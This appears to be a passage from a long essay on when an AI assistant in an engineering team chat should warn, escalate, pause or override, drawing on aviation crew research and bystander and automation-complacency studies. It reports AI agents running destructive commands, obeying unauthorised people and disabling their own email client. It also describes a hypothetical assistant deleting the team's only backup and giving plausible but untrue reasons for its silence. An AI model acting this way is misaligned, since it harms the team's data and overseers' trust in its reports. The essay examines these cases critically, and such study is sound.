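A mistaken warning wastes a few minutes, but a mistaken override can waste a night's work or cause the damage it was meant to prevent. The earlier rule for speaking, p × L × h > c, shows how much this difference matters. Here p is the probability that the lead really has no recent copy, and L is the expected loss of 6 hours. The chance that the intervention has an effect, h, is 0.7 for a warning and 1 for an action the assistant takes itself. The values of c, the downside of warning or overriding, are invented.

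| Action | Cost to the team | Worth it if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Post a second message | 15 minutes | 6% |
| Hold the migration before it starts | 4 hours | 67% |
| Stop it halfway and restore the old database | 40 hours | Never |

The lead's reply also changes p. Suppose the assistant begins 90 per cent sure that there is no recent copy, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the lead would answer "we'll be fine, go ahead" if she had one and a 10 per cent chance if she didn't. That answer lowers the odds that there is no copy from 9 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1, so p falls to about 53 per cent and a hold is no longer worthwhile. If she hasn't replied, p stays near 90 per cent and a hold may be worthwhile. The two cases roughly correspond to a captain who says no and a captain who has fallen ill.

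The strongest point in Mirsky's favour is that the same arithmetic can justify drastic action. If the next command would certainly destroy 200 hours of work, the 40-hour intervention would be justified at a probability of only 20 per cent. But a hold of a few minutes would usually prevent the same loss and take far less time. The assistant's estimate is also least reliable in these cases. It may believe it is looking at the only copy because it has no access to the server that holds the others.

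An AI can't list what it hasn't seen. A first officer can't either, but he has less to miss because he sits in the same cockpit as the captain and has the same instruments. The AI also can't correct its estimate by thinking harder about the same log. If it is 90 per cent confident but right only 60 per cent of the time, even the hold before the start does more harm than good.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic permit

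The developers' published rules favour objecting over acting independently. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, lets a model push back when a request conflicts with the user's long-term interests, but the model should respect the user's final decision. Under the spec, a model acting on someone's behalf should stay within an agreed scope and limit side effects. It also may not pursue separate goals, such as enforcing the law or reporting wrongdoing on its own initiative.

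Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude models may raise concerns, propose alternatives, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part, and should prefer any of these to drastic action on their own initiative. Anthropic's reasons apply to any AI in a chat. The model often lacks context, can't always verify what it reads or consult a colleague, and may be deliberately deceived. Many copies also run at once, so one bad judgement can be repeated across many conversations.

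The constitution also asks Claude to raise concerns before starting a task if possible, since a half-finished job may do more harm than one finished or never started. An assistant with concerns about a twelve-step database migration should raise them before the first step. If it refuses at the seventh, the lead may have a database that works in neither its old form nor its new one.

Such rules don't guarantee the behaviour. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which AI agents had email accounts and control of their own machines. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them and carried out destructive commands. One disabled its own email client to protect a secret, without reliably checking that the secret was gone.

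Mirsky, a co-author of the paper, would recognise a conflict between two goals in the email case. The agent had no tool for deleting a message, so it removed its access to all of them. This was out of proportion to the problem and did not solve it.

### Six options for the assistant

An assistant whose warning has gone unheeded has six options, from posting again to taking control.

| Option | In the migration | Authority it needs |
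|---|---|---|
| Repeat more plainly | Posts again at 3 p.m. with the 5:30 deadline | Permission to post |
| Ask for acknowledgement | Asks the lead to choose between a new backup and going ahead without one | Permission to post |
| Tell another responsible person | Alerts the lead's deputy at 4 p.m. | A person the team has named in advance |
| Decline its own part | Does not run the migration script | None beyond the right to refuse |
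| Pause a reversible step | Holds the 10 p.m. start until the lead confirms | Written permission for that step |
| Take control | Cancels the migration or blocks the lead's account | More than a team should grant |

The second message should add something new, such as the deadline and the fact that nobody has answered, since people have already had the chance to act on the first. To send it, the assistant needs to run again at 3 p.m., which may not happen. The software that Shapira and colleagues used could wake an agent every 30 minutes by default, but scheduled tasks often failed to start. A team that relies on a second challenge should check that the timer works.

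Crew resource management courses teach that communication hasn't happened until the receiver gives feedback, as Shively and colleagues explain. A lead can answer "Have you seen this?" with just a thumbs-up, so it is better for the assistant to ask for a decision: "Should Sam start a new backup before 5:30, or do you want to migrate without one?" If the lead answers that she made a copy by hand at noon, the assistant can thank her and drop the matter. If she writes "we'll be fine", it can ask once whether that means there is a newer copy.

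Suppose she replies that there isn't, and that she accepts the risk. Many teams would leave it there, but the records belong to customers, and the company may not want one engineer to accept that risk alone. The team's working agreement should specify whether one engineer may accept it. If not, the assistant should tell the deputy once and post in the chat that it has done so, as a nurse does when she asks for outside input. Going to the deputy in secret would make the lead wary of writing anything the assistant can read.

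The agreement should name the deputy. Otherwise, the assistant has to guess from what people write who is responsible, and the agents in *Agents of Chaos* often got this wrong. Contacting customers or a regulator goes beyond any chain of command inside the team, so the assistant shouldn't do it.

An assistant whose warning is ignored can decline to do its own part, as a guide dog stays on the kerb when told to cross into traffic. If the lead asks the assistant to run the script, it can answer that it won't without a backup, and that she can still run it herself. It should keep helping with everything that makes the evening's work safer, such as starting the backup or writing down how to reverse each step, because withdrawing from the whole project would leave the lead worse off than before.

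A pause is different because it affects somebody else's work. Suppose the migration will start automatically at 10 p.m. and the lead has been in meetings since lunch. The team can give the assistant permission to hold the start if there is no recent backup and nobody has answered. The assistant would then alert the lead, who could release the hold with one click. Likewise, in the working agreements that Shively and colleagues describe, the automation may follow a route by itself until it detects a hazard, and then it prompts a person to decide whether to proceed.

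The hold has the features that make Auto GCAS acceptable. It covers one event, depends on a check of the backup file itself, lasts until someone answers and is easy to override. It must apply only before the migration starts, because at 10:10 p.m. the migration is under way and stopping it can no longer be reversed.

An agreement of this kind lets the assistant go beyond declining its own part, but only as far as placing a hold that the lead can release. Shively and colleagues go further for aviation, suggesting that automation might contact air traffic control or, in extreme cases, take control of an aircraft whose pilot is incapacitated or seems to be acting with bad intent. But in a cockpit nobody else may be able to reach the controls, whereas an engineering team can phone the deputy.

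An assistant can take control in ways that look like help. The backup failed because the disk was full, and the obvious fix is to delete old files and try again. An assistant with permission to manage the server might do this at 5 p.m., after its messages had gone unanswered. But the largest old file could well be Monday night's backup, the team's only complete copy.

The FAA wants pilots to rehearse transfers of control in both directions, including one in which the first officer takes over and the captain immediately starts monitoring. An engineering team can rehearse the assistant's hold in an hour on a test database. The team schedules a migration without a backup and checks that the assistant holds it, then has the lead release the hold and checks that the assistant doesn't reimpose it. It should also schedule a migration with a good backup, to find out whether the assistant holds that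 too.

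## Who keeps watch once the AI is the one that warns

Before the assistant joined the chat, the lead may have checked the backup log herself ahead of every migration. Once the assistant has reported failed backups reliably for a few months, she and the other engineers have less reason to look. If it then misses one, nobody else may be watching. Long before machines could share this kind of work, psychologists were studying what people do when someone else might act.

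### The seizure on the intercom

In 1964 the New York Times reported that 38 people had witnessed the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and that none had tried to help or phoned the police. Later research has questioned that account, but the report led two psychologists to ask whether the number of witnesses was part of the reason. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had New York University students sit alone in small rooms and discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One supposed participant mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later began to stammer, choke and ask for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what the others were doing about it.

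The researchers varied how many people each student believed were listening and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

| Who could hear the seizure | Students | Reported it before the fit ended | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student alone | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| The student and one other | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| The student and four others | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

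Every student who believed they were the only witness eventually reported the seizure, but only 62 per cent of those who believed there were four other witnesses did. The students who did not report it were still concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Students in the larger groups said that the presence of others had made no difference to them.

Darley and Latané explained the result by diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less duty to act when others could. Witnesses also share any blame for doing nothing, and each can assume that someone has already gone for help.

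The victim needs only one witness to help. If each of n witnesses acts independently with probability P, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − P)^n. For five witnesses at 31 per cent each, that is 84 per cent, almost the same as for one witness alone. So the extra witnesses had not improved the victim's chance of getting help by the end of the fit, and early on they reduced it. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone witnesses had gone for help, compared with none of those in the largest groups.

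Later work narrowed the finding. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The effect was weaker when the emergency was dangerous and when the bystanders knew each other. The Psychologist describes one experiment in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50 per cent of those sitting alone went to help, compared with 6 per cent of those with company. When he was large, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent.

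Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?*, analysed surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 91 per cent of them, at least one bystander stepped in to calm the conflict or help the victim, and each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would intervene by 1.1. On average, about 16 people were present and fewer than four intervened. The footage can't show whether any one of those people would have been more likely to act if they had been alone.

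Engineers in a team chat know each other, which should weaken the effect. But a failed backup is less alarming than a street fight, and an engineer at his desk can't see whether a colleague is already dealing with it, just as the students couldn't. Diffusion of responsibility seems to occur in online work. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* cites a study of 32 brainstorming teams in which it helped explain why people in larger and more scattered teams put in less effort.

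### Sam, the lead and the empty chat

Adding an AI can make people less watchful in three ways. The first is diffusion of responsibility, as when Sam sees the failed backup but says nothing because he assumes the assistant will mention it.

Automation complacency means that people check a task less because they think a machine is monitoring it. Here the lead has stopped opening the log, so she never learns of the failure and, unlike Sam, has nothing to report.

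People can also read an AI assistant's silence as approval. For example, if a team lead posts her plan and the assistant doesn't respond, she might conclude that it has checked the backup and found it sound, but it may not have looked.

The lead sees the same empty chat whatever the reason for the assistant's silence, but how much it should reassure her depends on that reason. Suppose the backup fails one night in twenty and the assistant never raises a false alarm. If the assistant checks the log every time and misses one failure in five, the chance that the backup failed on a silent night is about 1 per cent, down from 5 per cent. If there is an even chance that the software never ran the assistant, the figure is about 3 per cent. If the assistant can't read the backup log, it is still 5 per cent.

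### Pilots and inspectors

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions. For some people the routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, and for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it had missed.

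People watched for malfunctions well when that was their only task, no matter how reliable the routine was. But the lead also has to run a migration and attend meetings.

Experience doesn't seem to protect people from relying too much on automation. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. The same is true of automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice or fail to act because it gave none. The review also found that training and instructions don't prevent this bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

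For *Designing a Better Error Trap*, Berman and Dismukes (2010) watched airline crews on 60 ordinary flights and recorded 899 departures from correct procedure, of which the crews caught 18 per cent. All three airlines required the monitoring pilot to call out when the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude. Crews missed this call or made it late 137 times, sometimes because they were sensibly dealing with something more urgent. Berman and Dismukes also recorded 67 cases in which pilots weren't monitoring the aircraft. Often a pilot was looking elsewhere while the autopilot turned the aircraft or levelled it off. They attributed this to over-reliance on equipment that rarely fails, but that is an interpretation, since they had no flights without an autopilot for comparison.

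Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) ran a more controlled test in *Lean back or lean in?*. They asked 42 students to look for defects, such as scratches and bad soldering, in 320 images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half worked after a robot arm called Panda had supposedly inspected the boards and marked the defects in red. The images were blurred except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the student looked at.

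The Panda robot marked defects perfectly for the first three-quarters of the session, then missed five in the last quarter. Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five, missing 15 per cent, while students working with the robot found 3.30, missing 34 per cent.

The students in the robot group uncovered about as much of each board as the others, spent as long on it, and said they felt just as responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues think the students looked at the defects without taking them in. If so, diffusion of responsibility, at least the kind that people can report in a questionnaire, doesn't explain the result. Complacency or trust in the robot's silence might, since a board without a mark looked the same whether it was sound or the robot had missed something. The experiment doesn't show whether complacency or trust was the cause.

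The evidence is fairly thin. The difference is significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for an effect in the predicted direction, and it is based on just five defects. An earlier experiment, in which people packed gift bags with a robot, found no drop in performance, though participants tended to report less effort.

### When two watchers are worse than one

A second watcher normally makes a team safer. Suppose a person working alone misses 10 of every 100 hazards and an AI misses 20. If their misses are unrelated, the person catches 18 of the 20 hazards the AI misses, so together they miss only 2.

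Now suppose she relaxes because the AI is watching, and misses 60 per cent of hazards. The pair then misses 60 per cent of the 20 hazards the AI misses, or 12, which is more than the 10 she misses alone. The break-even point is 50 per cent. In general, the pair does worse than she does alone if her relaxed miss rate is higher than h/a, where h is her miss rate when working alone and a is the AI's miss rate.

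If the AI misses fewer hazards than the person does, h/a is more than 1, and the pair cannot do worse than she did alone, however much she relaxes. Panda missed 5 of the 96 defects, about 5 per cent, while students working alone missed about 20 per cent. Students working with the robot overlooked 34 per cent of the defects it missed, so the pair missed under 2 per cent of all defects, provided that nobody removed a correct mark. If they had stayed as alert as the students who worked alone, the pair would have missed about 0.8 per cent. Relaxing roughly doubled the misses, but the pair still did far better than a person alone.

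A machine is therefore dangerous when it is worse than the person but good enough for her to relax. People may avoid this if they can see how good their partner is. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a study of people who double-check each other's work, cites earlier research in which people didn't reduce their effort when checking a moderately reliable partner and worked harder when checking a poor one.

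But a software team may not find out how good its assistant is. A missing backup does no visible harm unless the migration goes wrong. If 3 per cent of migrations go wrong, the team could go ahead without a backup about 33 times, on average, before it learned that the assistant had missed anything.

The figure of 2 hazards also depends on the misses being unrelated, and often they won't be. If the log records a backup as complete when the file is empty, the assistant and a person reading the same log will both miss the problem. Berman and Dismukes describe a captain who counts one check as two by answering a checklist question about cabin pressure from memory of an earlier glance at a gauge. The crew passes out from lack of oxygen. Something much like this happened before a Helios Airways jet crashed in Greece in 2005.

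The table shows what overlapping misses do to the pair.

| The person | How the misses overlap | Hazards the pair misses, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive, misses 10 | Not related | 2 |
| Attentive, misses 10 | The AI also misses half of hers | 5 |
| Attentive, misses 10 | The AI also misses all of hers | 10 |
| Relaxed, misses 60 | Not related | 12 |
| Relaxed, misses 60 | She misses everything the AI misses | 20 |

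Overlap can cancel the benefit of the AI, but an attentive person still catches her 90 hazards, so the pair can do worse than she would alone only if she relaxes. In the last row, she contributes nothing, and the team is exactly as safe as the AI alone.

The calculation also assumes that the team acts on every warning. If it acts on only 70 per cent, perhaps because there have been too many warnings, the AI's 80 catches fall to 56. The AI then effectively misses 44, and the break-even point falls from 50 to about 23 per cent.

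### AI members, effort and blame

An AI label alone doesn't seem to make people contribute less to a group. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), three people and a bot played ten rounds of a game in which each player chose how much of 100 tokens to put into a shared pot. The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. Among 236 participants, the label made no detectable difference to contributions, and a formal test ruled out an effect larger than 5 tokens. The bot's strategy also made little difference, whether it gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's average.

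This result usefully balances the one from the circuit boards, but giving tokens is a deliberate choice, and an engineer who is willing to do her share can still look at a log without taking it in. Players also saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell how much the AI had given.

When something goes wrong, a person who relied on an AI may get more of the blame than she expects. In the four studies of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), 1,801 people read stories about a bank employee who processed loans with a partner. The pair made an error, such as discriminating against applicants, and the story didn't show which of them had caused it. On a 100-point scale, people assigned the employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility if the partner was an AI than if it was a human colleague, even when the story asked them to imagine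 that they were the employee. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to a belief that an AI has less freedom to choose what it does.

The participants only imagined these errors, and the researchers didn't preregister the studies. They also didn't test whether people who expect the blame check more carefully. If the pattern holds at work, the lead could stop checking the backups because the assistant seems to be handling them, and then find that her colleagues hold her mostly responsible for the lost records.

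Teams may also learn the wrong lesson from a failure. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people play a naval battle game in which they divided five aircraft between attack and defence over as much as seven minutes, with an AI adviser for each task. After a bad result, players tended to blame one of the advisers and often changed decisions that had little to do with the loss. An engineering team with a backup program, an alarm and a chat assistant could similarly replace the assistant when the fault was a full disk that nobody was assigned to watch. A record of who checked what, and when, would make that mistake less likely.

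### What the remedies achieve

One remedy is to name a human owner for each serious hazard, such as making Sam responsible for backups. The closest comparison is Darley and Latané's experiment, in which people who believed they were the only witness responded faster and more often than those who believed others were present. The researchers didn't appoint anyone to respond, though, so this is only an analogy. Sam would also need a deputy to cover absences such as holidays.

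Ownership mainly counters diffusion of responsibility. It does less to prevent complacency, as the students who worked with the robot felt fully responsible and still missed more. Airlines also assign monitoring to a particular pilot, yet the crews that Berman and Dismukes watched caught only about 6 per cent of lapses in monitoring. When one first officer asked about the doors, the captain answered "Closed" while looking down at his flight bag, though a cargo door was open. The first officer caught the mistake. Berman and Dismukes recommend a habit they saw in another pilot, who pointed at each switch as he answered. Sam could do the equivalent by posting the time and size of the last complete backup, which he would have to look up.

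When the assistant finds a problem, it can address one person instead of the group. Going by the intercom figures, if five people each have a 62 per cent chance of eventually acting, at least one almost certainly will, so the main gain from naming Sam would be speed. The gain may be larger in a chat. The students couldn't see one another, but engineers can see that nobody has replied, and each may take the silence to mean that the failure isn't serious. Once Sam is named, though, the other four can relax, so it matters more that the assistant goes to the deputy if Sam doesn't answer. Neither step helps if the assistant has missed the hazard.

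A statement of what the assistant does not check is meant to keep the lead from taking its silence as approval. Suppose that 10 of the 100 hazards lie where the assistant can't see them, such as a customer demonstration that somebody arranged by phone. The assistant misses all 10 of these and 10 of the other 90. If the lead relaxes about everything and misses 60 per cent, the pair misses 12, as before. If she knows which 10 the assistant can't see and watches for them as carefully as she used to, she misses only 1 of them. The pair then misses that 1 and 6 of the other 10, for a total of 7, compared with the 10 she would miss working alone.

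A general disclaimer probably won't achieve this. Cymek and colleagues told the students that they would need to find defects the robot had missed, and the students in the robot group still overlooked a third of them. A specific statement when the team is making a decision seems more promising: "I checked the backup log at 2 p.m. I can't see who is using the old database tonight. Could you ask?" Developers should build the list of blind spots from the assistant's actual permissions instead of asking the model for it. The assistant should also post when a check finds nothing wrong, so that the team can treat a missing post as a missed check.

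People can also give their own judgement first. At the time-out before the migration, the lead would write down when the last complete backup finished before seeing the assistant's answer. This is meant to restore the independence that the figure of 2 missed hazards assumes, but it works only if she uses different evidence from the assistant. She could discover that the backup file was empty by trying to restore a few records from it, but not by rereading the log.

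The weakness of this remedy is that people find double-checking tedious. Airlines have pilots set the switches from memory and then verify them against a checklist, and in 48 of the 194 checklist lapses that Berman and Dismukes recorded, a pilot had skipped or skimped on the first step. If the lead knows that the assistant's answer is coming, she may wait for it. The software can prevent this by hiding the answer until she has entered hers. The team should reserve the procedure for scheduled checks on a few serious hazards, because an assistant that has already detected a failed backup should not wait for people to form their own view before reporting it.

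Parasuraman and colleagues found that people stayed more alert when the machine's reliability varied, which suggests another measure. A team could plant faults among its routine checks on a test database, mute the assistant, and count how many the engineers find. The faults should appear unannounced over several weeks, because engineers who know it is a drill will look harder than usual. On the figures above, engineers who miss more than 10 out of 20 would be safer without the assistant.

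## Whether an AI owes its team the same duty as a junior colleague

If Sam, a junior colleague responsible for the backups, reads in a log that one has failed and says nothing, his colleagues can blame him. If an AI assistant reads the same log and posts nothing, the team lead is no better off, but blaming the assistant seems odd. Whether the assistant had a duty to speak up depends on why a junior colleague has one.

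### Why a junior colleague must speak

Crew resource management requires crew members to offer relevant information without being asked. According to Shively and colleagues, this applies to subordinates as much as to decision makers, and someone with important information should keep trying different ways to convey it until it has clearly been understood.

Four things make it fair to demand that a first officer or a nurse speak up. She may see something that others miss, and she can act on it, at least by telling them. She shares the professional responsibility for the flight or the patient, even though a captain or surgeon leads. She will also have to answer for her silence, to her employer and perhaps to investigators.

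An AI assistant can also see what others miss, such as a log entry from 02:10, when Sam was probably asleep. But a nurse notices things because she is in the room, whereas the assistant needs somebody to give it access to the log and software to run it at the right time.

The assistant can also fulfill this duty, because the duty requires only sending a message. A nurse who can't take over an operation must still warn the surgeon. An assistant that can post only when somebody types its name can't warn anyone unprompted, but the team can change that setting.

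Professional responsibility is different, because the assistant holds no licence and no customer entrusted it with their records. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed Microsoft employees, who rated an AI on qualities such as taking ownership and explained their ratings. In 59 per cent of the explanations, employees said that accountability had to stay with people. One interviewee's worst case was an AI that made decisions the interviewee should have made, leaving a human to clean up the mess. These are opinions from one company, but they match how organisations currently assign blame.

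The assistant also isn't held accountable for its silence. The team can replace it and the developer can retrain it, but neither possibility made it more careful at the time. If the lead asks why it didn't mention the backup, it will give a plausible reason that may not be the real one.

The assistant's access and ability to post give the team good reason to want warnings from it. But it can't share responsibility or be held accountable for staying silent, so the duty to make sure it gives those warnings falls on the people who built it, set it up and rely on it, much as a landlord may owe tenants a working smoke alarm.

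An alarm's maker knows exactly when it will sound, but nobody can predict everything a language model will mention or leave out, which makes responsibility for its silence harder to assign. If the assistant stays silent for no reason anyone can trace, the developer can blame the team's settings and the team can blame the developer's model. People can still answer for what they could have checked, such as whether the assistant had access to the log and whether anyone had tested it with a planted failure. Employers answer for new staff in much the same way, without controlling every word they say.

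### NASA's proposal for automated teammates

Shively and colleagues propose designing automation to behave like a good crew member, which includes raising problems with the current plan. They expect speaking up to be easier for automation than for people, because subordinates in a cockpit are often scared to do it and automation won't be. They don't ask whether a machine can have duties.

The proposal relies on working agreements, which resemble an airline's standard procedures. Two pilots who have never met can fly together because both have learned the same procedures and know what the other will do. A working agreement sets out the goals, steps and division of responsibility for one kind of situation. People write it in advance, when they have time to think, and can put it into effect quickly when the situation arises.

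Responsibilities in the agreement can depend on conditions, including how busy someone is, so the team can specify when the automation should alert people to a problem and when it should offer an alternative. A workload condition is harder to apply than a fixed threshold, because the automation has to detect that the pilot is overloaded, and the pilot has to know that the automation has changed its behavior. Shively and colleagues suggest that pilots could make the change themselves, by voice or with a button or dial. They also suggest the preflight briefing as a natural time to define the agreement.

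An agreement for database changes might look like this.

| What the agreement sets | For the migration |
|---|---|
| Situation | Someone announces a change to the live database |
| Goal | No customer loses a record |
| Who does what | The assistant checks the last complete backup, Sam makes a new one if necessary, and the lead decides whether to start |
| When the assistant speaks up | The last complete backup is more than 24 hours old |
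| To whom | The person who announced the change and Sam, in the team chat |
| When people are busy | If the lead has declared an outage, the assistant waits, but only until the latest useful time |

If the lead posts her plan at 2 p.m. on Wednesday, the last complete backup, from 11:40 p.m. on Monday, is 38 hours old. The team settled beforehand whether such a problem is serious enough to mention and whether the lead will mind, so the assistant doesn't have to decide.

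An AI teammate still needs some judgement to know when to speak up. Flight automation can calculate a risk and compare it with a threshold, but a language model has to work out whether "moving the tables over tonight" counts as a change to the live database. Even without fear, a model can stay quiet because it was trained to defer. Shively and colleagues make a design argument but don't test it, and they leave open how to make people listen, asking what an automated teammate could do in place of a touch on the shoulder.

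Laboratory research suggests why an explicit duty to volunteer information could help. *AI-teaming* (Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, 2024), a review of studies of teams that mix people and AI, describes one in which three-member teams operated drones. Teams with an AI member volunteered and requested less information than all-human teams, and performed worse. The AI systems were older than those on sale now, and the results don't show that written agreements would close the gap.

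### The case against calling it a teammate

Some researchers think that comparing a machine to a junior colleague is a mistake. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his 2021 book *Human-Centered AI*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that a product's designers and sellers are legally and morally responsible, not the computer. He notes that the US Air Force stopped calling its drones "unmanned" and began calling them "remotely piloted" to make clear who was responsible for them.

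Shneiderman quotes Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass of Stanford University, who wrote that "robots fail as teammates". They argued that calling a robot a teammate implies it can fill a human role, so people treat it as a human colleague and react badly when it falls short. Nass's earlier experiments had shown that people respond socially to computers that act like humans. Shneiderman replies that this doesn't make humanlike computers a good idea, because another design might work better.

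One of his examples is a rescue robot whose designers had it send text messages describing what its camera showed, although a photo or video would have given the operators more information, faster. A chat assistant that paraphrases a log when it could attach the line itself has the same flaw.

A designer following Shneiderman's approach might replace the conversation with a display, such as "Last complete backup: Monday, 11:40 p.m." beside the button that starts the migration. The lead would see it at the right moment without anyone correcting her in public. For backups, this is probably better than relying on an assistant. But like a script that blocks the migration, the display covers only hazards its designer expected, so it wouldn't warn her about a customer demonstration on the old database. It also helps only someone who is looking at it.

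Shively and colleagues agree with Shneiderman about responsibility, saying that the pilot will remain in command and ultimately responsible for the foreseeable future. Shneiderman does not object to users calling their computers teammates. They disagree about what designers should copy from human teams. Speaking up unprompted seems worth copying for hazards that nobody planned a display for.

Calling an AI a "teammate" doesn't establish who owes what, because researchers apply the word to very different things. Hughes and Habli mention two studies that each describe a "human-AI team". In one, a person and a facial recognition system decided whom to let into a building. In the other, two people and an AI carried out aerial photography. Schmutz and colleagues think many of the AI "team members" in experiments are really tools.

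An article in Communications of the ACM defends a compromise, treating the AI as a "co-pilot". In this metaphor, the pilot directs the co-pilot, makes the critical decisions, has ultimate responsibility and understands the flight more fully. The metaphor gets the responsibility right but leaves out a real co-pilot's duty to challenge the captain. Airlines have taught co-pilots to do this for more than forty years, because captains sometimes understand the situation less fully than their co-pilots do.

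### An objection that costs nothing

A first officer who calls for a go-around risks annoying the captain, and she will be in the aircraft if it crashes. Her objection is therefore informative even before she gives her reasons, because she probably wouldn't have spoken if she weren't worried. An AI assistant risks nothing by objecting, so its objection is less informative without reasons.

As an invented example, suppose that one plan in ten has a serious problem. A nervous engineer speaks up on 60 per cent of the bad plans and 2 per cent of the good ones, while an AI assistant speaks up on 95 per cent of the bad plans and 20 per cent of the good ones.

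| Who objects | Bad plans they miss | Chance that an objection is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous engineer | 40% | 77% |
| Assistant | 5% | 35% |

The assistant misses far fewer problems, as Shively and colleagues expect of automation without fear. But the lead would be right to take an unexplained "I don't like this" more seriously from the engineer than from the assistant, so the assistant has to support its warnings with evidence, such as the log entry. A record of its past warnings would also help. If the lead can see that 31 of the last 40 were correct, she has a reason to stop and read the next one.

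### No share in the outcome

People may also feel that a machine with nothing to lose has no right to challenge them. Cheng, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication*, studied this with 12 university students in groups of three. Each group spent 15 minutes in a Discord chat, dividing ten points between fixing a product's defects, improving its business pitch and doing user research. The researchers had given each student a different preference. An AI called Spritz watched for disagreements, asked the students privately for their reasons, and posted an anonymous summary to the group.

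Afterwards, the students discussed what such an AI might do in future. Some wanted it to challenge the team, because people hold back awkward ideas for fear of embarrassment. One student called it a challenger "with relatively little baggage". But another said that an AI can't take responsibility for what it says, so the team shouldn't treat it as a member. A third expected that, in a deadlock, people could dismiss the AI's judgement as "not understanding the situation". Cheng and colleagues conclude that an AI's detachment makes it easy for the AI to raise a challenge, but also easy for people to reject it.

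One student felt that Spritz's private questions had challenged her reasoning, but the study did not test an AI that challenges a whole team, so the students were imagining that role. They were also dividing points in an invented scenario with no right answer. Budget decisions depend on priorities, and people may reasonably want those who will live with the results to make them, but whether a backup exists is a question of fact. The lead can tell the assistant that postponing the migration is none of its business, but that doesn't address the log entry. An assistant with no stake should therefore be firmest about facts and leave the trade-offs to people.

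### What the team settled outside the chat

The assistant may remember every message in the chat but not know what was arranged by phone. Suppose the lead phoned to have the company's order form closed on Monday evening, in preparation for the migration. Monday's backup then contains every record, and the migration can safely go ahead. The assistant's report that last night's backup failed would be correct, but its advice to postpone would be wrong.

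Good recall can make this worse. The lead may have written in March that every migration needs a same-day backup, then relaxed the rule at a meeting in June. The assistant could still quote the March message word for word in October.

Shively and colleagues give a similar example from aviation. When a passenger falls ill, the automation may have data on every airport within range, but the pilot may know more about the hospitals near them. Interviewees at Microsoft also said that AI tools missed whatever the organisation had never recorded. One of them still expected an AI with access to the relevant documents to have all the background "just from the jump", but did not expect the same of a person.

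A new engineer misses phone calls too, but she sees the lead come out of a meeting and can ask what was decided. Over several months she learns which decisions never reach the chat. The assistant can't learn this unless somebody writes those decisions down. It should therefore treat the lead's "we've dealt with that" as new information and ask what has changed.

### The same mistake in a thousand teams

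Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, while different junior engineers make different ones. For example, 1,000 teams might use the same backup program when an update changes the wording of its log. If each team relies on a different engineer, and each engineer has a 1 per cent chance of reading a failed backup as complete, about ten teams will make that mistake. If they all rely on the same model, and it has a 1 per cent chance of misreading the new wording, probably no team will make the mistake, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 will.

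The average is ten teams in both cases. Real copies would not agree perfectly, because each reads a different chat. But a failure in 1,000 companies on the same night is much harder to recover from than ten scattered failures. In 2025, an OpenAI update that made GPT-4o more flattering similarly reached all its users within days.

Sharing one model also has an advantage, because when one team reports a misreading, the developer can correct it for everyone, whereas a captain who explains a misreading to a first officer teaches only that officer. The developer therefore has a duty that no junior colleague has, to look for patterns in the errors and warn the other teams before the fix is ready. A team can protect itself by having a script check the size of the backup file, since the script won't make the same mistake as the model.

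### Several people to serve at once

A junior engineer usually has one manager, but an assistant in a group chat takes requests from everybody. Suppose a backup failed because Sam forgot to clear a full disk last week. He privately asks the assistant how to free space, and asks it not to mention the failure until he has fixed it. An hour later, the lead announces a migration that depends on the backup. The assistant can't keep Sam's secret and also protect the lead's plan.

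One Microsoft employee objected to AI mediating between people, saying that neither side should trust it to have their best interests at heart. Cheng and colleagues recommend letting people review, change or withhold anything an AI passes on from a private conversation. That control works for opinions, but Sam could use it to withhold the one fact the lead needs.

A friend of Sam's would probably go back to him first. The assistant can do the same and tell him, "The lead is relying on last night's backup. Will you tell her, or shall I? She needs to know by 5:30." If he doesn't answer in time, the assistant should tell the lead that the backup failed, without repeating what he wrote about forgetting the disk.

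The team should agree on this rule before anyone confides in the assistant. Even then, some people may stop asking it for help with mistakes, so the rule should cover only serious hazards.

### A junior who never becomes a peer

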